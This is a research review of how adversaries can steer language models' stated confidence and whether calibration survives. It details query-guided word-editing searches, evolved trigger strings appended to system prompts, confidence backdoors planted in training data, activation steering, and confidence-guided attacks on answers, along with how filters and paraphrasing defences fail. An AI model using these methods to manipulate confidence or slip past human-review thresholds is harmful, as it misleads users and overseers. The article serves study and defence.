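# Can adversaries steer a language model's stated confidence, and does calibration survive pressure?

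## What a model's confidence is and how calibration is measured

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. A user can also ask the model how sure it is of an answer, and will usually get a percentage. People use that percentage to help decide what to check, and automated systems use it too, for instance to send an answer to a human reviewer when the confidence falls below a set threshold. The percentage is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Statisticians call this match calibration. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

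The standard tools for measuring calibration come from weather forecasting, where no one is trying to make the forecast worse. Language models can face deliberate interference. A user can insist that a right answer is wrong, a web page can contain a planted falsehood, and someone with influence over training can teach a model to be confident in wrong answers. Whether calibration survives this pressure depends partly on how researchers measure confidence, because they use several methods that often give different results.

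### Ways of reading confidence

Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the certainty a model expresses in its output. It is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which requires the model to return the letter of its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that this method needs only the output text, so it works even with the most closed commercial models.

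Models also express doubt in ordinary words such as "probably" or "I am not certain". Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of 16 models, identifies hedges and other markers of uncertainty in free text. This method also needs only the model's text, but the words have to be converted into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two conversions. One used the probabilities that 123 survey respondents attached to phrases like "almost certain". The other used how often the model was right when it used each phrase, measured on a separate set of questions.

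Token probability comes from inside the model. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its answer, such as B. For a longer answer, researchers combine the probabilities of all its tokens, often as a geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the result. Measuring token probability requires the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities, and many commercial providers offer neither. P(True) is a related measure. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True".

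Agreement among repeated samples needs only text again, though at several times the cost. One asks the same question $M$ times with some randomness switched on and counts how many of the sampled answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\},$$

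so that eight matches in ten samples give a confidence of 0.8.

These measures can all differ for the same answer because they capture different things. A token probability measures how likely a string of text is, and only indirectly how likely a claim is to be true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last but the sentence is false. The probability also splits among phrasings, so "Washington" and "George Washington" each get only part of it even though they are the same answer.

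An answer's token probability also depends heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. It held each answer fixed and measured its token probability after the bare question and again after the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The mean token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Token probabilities were too low for the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. In 8 pairs, the change of context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated. A claim that one is better calibrated than the other therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompt preceded the answer when its token probability was measured.

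Stated confidence has a different weakness, because it is generated text and follows patterns common in text. Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% in multiples of five, and suspect that the models were imitating how people talk. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found the same clustering in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, where 13,121 of 15,000 replies stated 90 or more. They also let the models pass instead of answering, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. Under those rules, passing gives a better expected score only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. It is hard to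 say whether the stated figure or the decision to pass should count as the model's confidence.

Small models can state confidence far above their token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models and found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items. How models produce the stated number may partly explain the gap. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises interpretability work that found internal signals accounting for variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain.

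Agreement among samples measures how stable a model's answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions each and drew three further samples per question. All three samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The test is tiny, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since a misconception the model learned in training will turn up in every sample.

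### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions, with confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 on question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

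No finite test can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten. For each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

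The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 17. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 24. Dividing the combined total of 41 by the 200 answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

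A model that is right on the same 140 questions but states 70% every time has an ECE of zero, which is perfect, yet its confidence is useless for picking out the answers to check. It lacks discrimination, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the model with two levels of confidence scores about 0.62. AUROC does not measure calibration, since adding ten points to every confidence leaves it unchanged.

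The Brier score reflects both faults and can be split to show how much each contributes. It equals the calibration error in squared form, minus resolution (a reward for discrimination), plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. For the two-level model that is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, against 0.210 for the constant one. Nearly all of the score here comes from the difficulty of the questions, so a Brier score may depend very little on the model itself.

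Both faults occur in practice. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated versions of the readings on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but it also had only half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Judging an attack or defence by ECE alone can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

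### How well models do when nobody interferes

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the researchers labelled the options with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Further training on human feedback, which turns a raw model into an assistant, also made the probabilities look badly miscalibrated.

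For that last problem there was a cheap remedy. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had popularised for neural networks in general, divides the model's raw scores $z_k$ by one positive constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. If two options have scores four points apart, the leading one gets a probability of 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.83 at $T=2.5$. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. Kadavath and colleagues found that $T=2.5$ largely repaired their assistant model's calibration on three tests. One chooses $T$ using held-out questions with known answers. As Guo and colleagues state, this assumes that later questions come from the same distribution, but an adversary tries to make them different.

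In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated when asked was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with half the ECE. Those probabilities were not available for many of the models, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples per question. The comparison was therefore closer to one between stated confidence and agreement among samples. Xiong and colleagues reported weaker results for stated confidence. When GPT-4 was simply asked for its confidence, its AUROC averaged only 0.627 over eight datasets.

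Some newer models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words recalled from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

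| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Five of the fifteen did worse than the random guesser, including Flash-Lite, a recent release. The differences among the top scorers are within the variation between runs. The human baseline is limited because it comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question. Still, the best models' stated confidence was clearly informative about whether they were right.

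That impression weakens on other tasks, even with later models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the worst gap among the eight was 59.6 points. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs. GPT-6 Sol had an ECE of 0.157 when judging whether texts contained fabrications in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). Across the decision models in that study, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%.

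Calibration errors are largest on questions at the edge of a model's ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested models on questions about events after their training had ended. Accuracy varied little, from 64% to 69%, while ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10%. This is a harsh test because a model that picks problems it rates as feasible will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

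A model's calibration depends on the kind of question it is asked, so measuring the effect of pressure requires comparing the same model on the same questions with and without it. Developers publish little that could serve as the baseline without pressure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

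### Two ways in which pressure breaks calibration

Pressure here means anything that pushes a model to change its answer or its confidence without giving it good evidence. Pressure is an attack when someone applies it on purpose to make the answer or the confidence wrong. Calibration is a relation between confidence and accuracy, so pressure can disrupt it by changing either one. The example of the model with 200 answers shows both cases.

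| | First 100 answers | Second 100 answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | state 90%, 80 right | state 60%, 60 right | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| Confidence falls, answers stay | state 60%, 80 right | state 60%, 60 right | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| Answers change, confidence stays | state 90%, 50 right | state 60%, 60 right | 0.20 | 0.325 |

In the middle row, the model has kept every answer but lowered its confidence in the more accurate half. Its confidence no longer distinguishes that half from the other, and a reviewer who checks everything below 80% now has twice as much to read. In the bottom row, someone has talked the model out of 30 right answers, and it is as confident in the replacements as it was in the originals. This failure is much worse, but average confidence stays at 75%, so monitoring confidence scores alone would miss it. Testing whether calibration survived requires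 grading the answers as well.

Pressure can also improve the ECE by accident, because many models start out overconfident and lowering their confidence can bring it closer to their accuracy. If the model's confidence in the first hundred answers in the example fell from 90% to 80%, the ECE would fall to zero, even though the answers would be no more accurate. And if an attack lowered accuracy and confidence by the same amount, the model would stay as well calibrated as before while getting more answers wrong.

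A model's confidence should still change in response to good evidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it estimated an 18% chance that it knew. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. On arithmetic problems, sound hints raised the estimate more than hints that led to a wrong answer, but the faulty hints still raised it somewhat.

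Bayes' rule can distinguish evidence from pressure. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and the user objects. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the objection is evidence that the answer is wrong, and confidence should drop to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67%. If they object equally often to both, confidence should stay at 80%. An attacker who objects whatever the answer is provides no evidence, but may use the same words as an honest user. A fair test of resistance to pressure therefore needs a matching test with real evidence, because a model that ignores every objection would pass the first test alone.

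The results also depend on how confidence is measured. In the dialogues in *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) barely changed when the researchers repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when they contradicted it. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns rather than the evidence.

### Where an adversary can act

The user's message is the point most exposed to attack, because anyone with an ordinary account can reword a question, add text, object or argue. Stated confidence appears in the output, so an attacker can try a change, read the new percentage and try again. Obadinma and Zhu's attacks use this feedback to search for changes that lower the confidence score while keeping the meaning of the text close to the original.

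An adversary can also act through material from third parties, such as web pages, retrieved documents, e-mails and the output of other programs. The adversary may never speak to the model, and the user may be a victim who doesn't know the material is false. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language models typically had no explicit way to tell their own words from text supplied by someone else. Chat systems now mark whose turn it is, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that assistant models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This tendency is not a safeguard, because a false sentence in a retrieved document isn't marked as false.

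The system prompt is the text that an operator places before every conversation. It often includes instructions on how to report confidence and one or two worked examples. An attacker needs more access to change the system prompt than to change a user's question, but one change affects all later questions, including those from users who mean no harm. Obadinma and Zhu treat the system prompt, its examples and the user's question as separate targets.

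The earliest point of attack is the training data. Someone who can add to or alter a developer's fine-tuning examples can change how the model expresses confidence, and the change persists wherever people use the model. The change can also be a backdoor, which takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Tests without the trigger will then show the same calibration as if no one had tampered with the model.

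## Wording changes and added text designed to alter stated confidence

Attacks on a model's confidence began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes and give each class a probability. An ordinary adversarial attack changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier picks the wrong class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, changed only the probability of the chosen class. Their attack lowered confidence in correctly classified pictures by moving them towards the boundary between classes, and raised confidence in misclassified pictures by moving them further from it. Accuracy did not change, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack, but confidence became a poor guide to which classifications were right.

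Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, developed four attacks of this kind against two types of image network. One lowers confidence on every picture and another raises it. A third lowers it on right predictions and raises it on wrong ones, and the last moves each confidence to a random target. Lowering confidence on right predictions while raising it on wrong ones does the most damage, and the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier has $K$ classes and is right on a share $q$ of the pictures. Each wrong prediction can reach a confidence of 1, which leaves a gap of 1 between confidence and accuracy. Each right prediction can fall to about $1/K$, the lowest probability at which its class still leads, which leaves a gap of $1 - 1/K$. The largest possible ECE is therefore

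$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

For a classifier that is right 90% of the time over 100 classes, the upper limit on calibration error is 0.991, and an attacker can reach it without changing any predictions. In practice, Obadinma and colleagues produced severe miscalibration with a small number of queries.

A language model's stated confidence is in one respect harder to attack than an image classifier's probability. The classifier's probability moves a little with almost every change to the image, so the attacker can see whether the change helped. Stated confidence moves in coarse steps, often of five points, and may not move at all when a word changes.

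### A search guided only by the reported percentage

Obadinma and Zhu, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, found that a search can succeed even with this coarse signal. Let $X$ be the original text, $\hat{X}$ the altered text and $C(\hat{X})$ the confidence that the model states after reading it. The attack looks for

$$\min_{\hat{X}} C(\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(X,\hat{X}) > 0.8,$$

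where Sim is a similarity score from a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences.

Two versions of the search remove each word in turn to find the words whose removal lowers the percentage most. They then try synonyms or misspellings for those words and keep a change if the percentage falls and the similarity score stays high enough. Two simpler versions make random typing errors, or replace, swap and delete words. Every version stops if the answer changes.

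The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). The researchers asked for confidence in four ways:

- The model gives a letter and a percentage directly.
- The model reasons step by step first.
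- The model states a confidence for each step as well as for the final answer, and the researchers combine the figures.
- The model answers three times with some randomness, and the researchers take the commonest answer and average the percentages.

They attacked the user's question, the system prompt and the worked example separately.

They also looked for trigger text, a single string that lowers confidence on many questions when an attacker appends it to the system prompt. It works on an unmodified model, unlike a backdoor. An evolutionary search scores candidate strings by how far they lower average confidence, keeps the best, and recombines and mutates them. By the paper's formula and settings, one search takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model, but the attacker can then reuse the string indefinitely. The basic version produces strings of unrelated words, while a variant has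 GPT-4 write and revise readable sentences.

### How far confidence fell

As a baseline, Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews from an existing adversarial benchmark, altered to cause wrong answers without regard to confidence. These reviews lowered average stated confidence by at most 5 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy on them fell from 100% to about 86%, so its confidence fell much less than its accuracy. The averages below show larger effects from the targeted searches.

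| Attack | Model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Share of answers with changed confidence | Average fall on those (points) | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29.3% | 18.5 | 22.2% |
| Words replaced, swapped or deleted in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% |
| Same | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% |
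| Same | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 46.7% | 11.9 | 25.0% |
| Trigger of unrelated words | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 66.2% | 17.2 | 55.9% |
| Same | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 41.9% | 3.1 | 6.9% |
| Trigger in readable sentences | Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 43.3% | 6.6 | 7.2% |
| Same | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 69.0% | 9.1 | 6.5% |
| Random words, no search | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 57.7% | −0.1 | 45.2% |
| Same | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 39.1% | 1.9 | 5.9% |

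For most questions, the search found no rewording that lowered confidence, but where it succeeded, confidence fell by nearly 20 points on the smaller models and about 12 on GPT-4o. A fall of that size could lead a user to check an answer they would otherwise have trusted. The word-editing attack affected a larger share of GPT-4o's answers than of Llama-3-70B's. Confidence was easiest to change when the model stated it for each step, although this format had been the least overconfident before the attack.

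For the two simplest formats, editing words in the system prompt lowered confidence by 11.2 points on average, compared with about 5 for the same edits to the question. Edits to the system prompt can damage the instructions for reporting confidence. The largest drop was for Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on StrategyQA, where average confidence fell from 92.4% to 51.8%. In the same test, GPT-3.5's confidence fell only from 95.2% to 92.0%. Editing the worked example lowered confidence by 9.0 points, slightly less than editing the system prompt, but changed more answers.

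The random-word control is needed to interpret the last column. Random words changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's right answers but barely changed its average confidence. The optimised trigger changed 55.9%. Much of the damage to this model's answers therefore came simply from adding clutter to the prompt, but lowering its confidence required optimising the trigger.

The largest effect of a trigger was a 29.5-point fall in confidence, for Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA, but that figure may be unreliable. The published percentages imply that the model got only 11 of the 200 questions right before the attack, far fewer than random guessing would give, which suggests a problem with the format of its replies or with the scoring. When the scoring program found no confidence in a reply, it recorded the value for a pure guess, 25% on a four-option question, so a trigger that merely garbled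 the reply would count as a large loss of confidence. The claim that attacks changed up to 100% of right answers is also weak, because in one of the conditions behind it the 100% represents seven answers.

A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the question kept its meaning. Deleting one important word can change a question's meaning while leaving the score high, and a model should then change its answer. Replacing words with synonyms is less likely to change the meaning, and it changed about half as many right answers as the attack that could also delete words. In the format that averages three random samples, a search that keeps the lowest confidence reading will also include some drops that are due to chance.

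The word-editing attack can lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma and Zhu repeated the attack but rejected any edit that changed the answer. Confidence still fell by 9.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 on GPT-3.5, almost the same as without the restriction. Earlier researchers had found that attackers can also change an image classifier's confidence without changing its answer.

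Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o but fell in 14 of 24 for Llama-3-70B, probably because Llama was more overconfident to begin with. The harm was clearer on the medical questions, where GPT-4o had started out fairly well calibrated. The word-editing attack raised its ECE from 0.097 to 0.229 when it reasoned step by step.

### Robust or merely insensitive

Other tests in the same paper seem to show that stated confidence is very stable. Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. The models' answers changed more often as more words were deleted. In another test, the researchers took responses that gave a confidence for each step, replaced half of those figures with random numbers, and had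 the model state its overall confidence again. That overall confidence usually fell by no more than 10 to 20 points.

This stability is better described as insensitivity. The answer options probably remained in the prompt, but without most of the question they hardly justify nearly the same confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scores confidence separately for robustness to harmless rewording and for sensitivity to answers with different meanings. Stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence figure. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. A model that always states 95% would also score highly for robustness.

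*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the confidence scores of some newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, clustered at 93% to 95% whether the answer was right or wrong. An attacker would have trouble moving such scores, but they would already be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence changes a lot when someone asks for a different number. Obadinma and Zhu added twelve short phrases about confidence to the questions. When the models answered directly, asking for a low score cut Llama-3-8B's confidence from about 87% to 26% and GPT-3.5's from about 94% to 32%. A first-person remark claiming 25% confidence, with no instruction, had nearly the same effect, lowering both models to about 32% or 33%. Across all the phrases and formats that lowered confidence, the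 average drop was 21.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 26.8 for GPT-3.5, several times the drop from the rewording attacks.

Phrases that raised confidence added 6.7 and 6.5 points on average, as starting levels left less room for an increase. The increase could still be large where the starting level was lower. When GPT-3.5 gave a confidence for each step, it stated about 69% on average, and a remark claiming complete certainty raised this to 97%. The same phrases usually had less effect in the system prompt. With a request for a low score there, GPT-3.5 still stated 66% when answering directly.

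An operator may have good reasons to ask for cautious figures, and a model that complies is following instructions. But the instruction contains no evidence about whether a particular answer is right, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the model's confidence. Compliance also makes an attack harder to distinguish from an instruction. The readable triggers evolved from sentences that indirectly encouraged low confidence, which may explain why they worked on GPT-3.5 while strings of unrelated words mostly failed. They also worked on new subjects. Triggers optimised on TruthfulQA lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by about 8 points there, by 9.3 on StrategyQA and by 5.6 on the medical questions.

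### The gap between stated confidence and token probability

If an attack made the model itself less certain, its token probability should fall too. Obadinma and Zhu tested this on Llama-3-8B in the simplest format, comparing the stated percentage with the probability of the answer's letter relative to the other options. On StrategyQA, swapping in synonyms lowered stated confidence from 43.0% to 26.7%, but token probability rose from 92.3% to 93.7%. Introducing typing errors instead lowered stated confidence to 20.3% and raised token probability to 95.7%.

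StrategyQA is an extreme case, and the model's confidence figures there were odd even before the attacks, since confidence in the likelier of two options should be at least 50%. On the other two datasets, both measures fell by a few points. The researchers also report that attacks weakened the correlation between the measures, but that correlation was already weak or negative. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, it ranged from −0.52 to 0.31 before the attack, and the attack lowered it in only seven.

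*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) helps explain why a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities. It tested how well a simple linear readout of the model's internal activations could predict the confidence it would state. Activations just before the answer, which determine the answer's token probabilities, explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at a point after the answer explained about 75%. Interventions at the earlier point did not change the stated confidence. The model seems to form its stated confidence by assessing the finished answer, in a separate computation from the one that chose it, so text in the prompt can affect one without affecting the other.

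Someone with access to the model's internals can exploit this separation directly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that controls stated confidence. Adding it raised the stated percentage and subtracting it lowered it, almost in proportion to the amount, on both mathematics and trivia questions. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified short word sequences in a model's written reasoning that are associated with high or low confidence, and suppressing them changed the model's confidence estimates. These findings suggest that small wording changes may matter because they alter the cues on which the model bases its percentage, though nobody has traced Obadinma and Zhu's attacks through a model in this way.

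### Paraphrasing, random changes and filters

Obadinma and Zhu tested several defences against trigger text, all taken from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Most of the tests used the readable triggers, which are harder to detect.

The paraphrasing defence has another model rewrite the system prompt to try to disable the trigger. When Llama-3-8B answered medical questions directly, the trigger alone lowered its average confidence by 0.9 points. After paraphrasing, its confidence was 34.5 points below the original level. Even when the prompt contained no trigger, paraphrasing raised average confidence on StrategyQA by 24.8 points in one format and lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on the medical questions by 20.8 points in another. The rewritten prompt may have lost some of the instructions on how to report confidence. If so, paraphrasing would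 be a poor defence for any system that depends on a fixed reply format.

The random-perturbation defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and combines the results. A majority vote can keep the answer correct, because most copies may still give the right one. But the researchers averaged confidence over the copies, so disturbances in any copy affected the result. On Llama-3-8B, the defence changed the stated confidence for at least 71.5% of the prompts without a trigger, and in some conditions for nearly all of them.

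A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and rejects text above a threshold, which the researchers set high enough to pass every ordinary prompt. When the triggers were made of unrelated words, the filter caught between 86% and 100% of the prompts where the trigger had lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence. When the triggers were readable, it caught less than half of such prompts in eight of nine conditions. An attacker targeting Llama-3-8B therefore faces a trade-off, because the triggers with the strongest average effect are also the easiest to detect. This trade-off doesn't protect GPT-3.5, because the readable triggers had the stronger effect there and the researchers could not obtain the probabilities the filter needs from that model.

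Two further filters did no better on readable triggers. A commercial-style gibberish scanner caught nothing in five of nine conditions on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4, asked to look for attempts to lower confidence, flagged at most 24.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5 in any condition, and in one condition it wrongly flagged 18.7% of harmless prompts. Models were also about as vulnerable when asked to give the answer and the confidence in separate steps, or to use phrases such as "fairly certain" instead of percentages.

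### Raising confidence, and newer models

Obadinma and Zhu searched only for attacks that lower confidence. They considered attacks that raise it possible but limited, because stated confidence is already high. In many uses, a false increase is more dangerous because it can let a wrong answer pass a check, while a false decrease mostly causes unnecessary work.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) added criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to prompts. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability, so an adversary may not need to search for wording that raises confidence. Telling the model to base its figure on its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the relation. Worked examples with very high confidence scores raised the model's own scores and made them vary less. An adversary who can edit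 the example in a system prompt could therefore reduce discrimination without changing any question.

Extra context can have the same effect by accident. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models word-for-word identical partial solutions, with and without additional context around the problem, and asked how confident they were. On average, the models stated more confidence with the extra context.

In an earlier test, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) inserted a "confidence booster", text written to inflate confidence, into prompts and found that uncertainty measures performed worse on several datasets. Measures based on token probability worsened most on GPT-4o-mini, while those based on agreement among samples were less affected. Typing errors made little difference to most measures, but these errors were random, whereas Obadinma and Zhu's search selected errors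 that lowered confidence.

The most thorough recent attack that both raises and lowers confidence targets models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images to lower confidence on right answers and raise it on wrong ones. They changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and required the model's entire written answer to stay identical. Across four open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions, the median AUROC of seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 on unaltered images and at most 0.09 under attack. An AUROC that low means wrong answers nearly always have higher confidence than right ones.

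An attacker would rarely know which answers are right, so the researchers also tested an attack that lowers high confidence and raises low confidence. AUROC then fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than chance, on the two measures that allowed a fair test. To check whether the attack was exploiting changes in the probabilities of words the model had not chosen, they held the whole distribution close to the original, and 62% of the effect remained. However, the attack needs full access to the model's internals, and the main results concern token probability and other internal measures. Results for stated confidence appear only in a supplement.

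The newest evidence on text comes from *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), which tested models that choose actions on web pages with planted text, without reasoning first. Across eight combinations of model and planted text, ECE ranged from 0.069 to 0.528 and exceeded 0.38 in six. In one condition, the models chose correctly 36.6% of the time with an average confidence of 76.0%. None of these studies repeats Obadinma and Zhu's search on a leading commercial model from 2026, so it is unknown how far such a search would move the confidence of current systems.

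### Stated confidence as a guide for attacking the answer

A model's stated confidence can be useful even to an attacker who only wants the model to give a wrong answer. Most wording changes leave the answer the same, so an attacker who sees only the model's answers cannot tell a useless change from one that almost worked. Existing methods therefore first replace many words until the answer changes, then restore as much of the original text as they can, which takes many queries.

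*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, ICLR 2025) uses stated confidence to fill in the missing information. Its method asks the model for several guesses, each with a confidence rating from "lowest" to "highest", and combines them into an approximate probability for the current answer. It then replaces words with synonyms one at a time, keeps the replacements that reduce this probability, and stops when the answer changes. It changes at most five words in each text.

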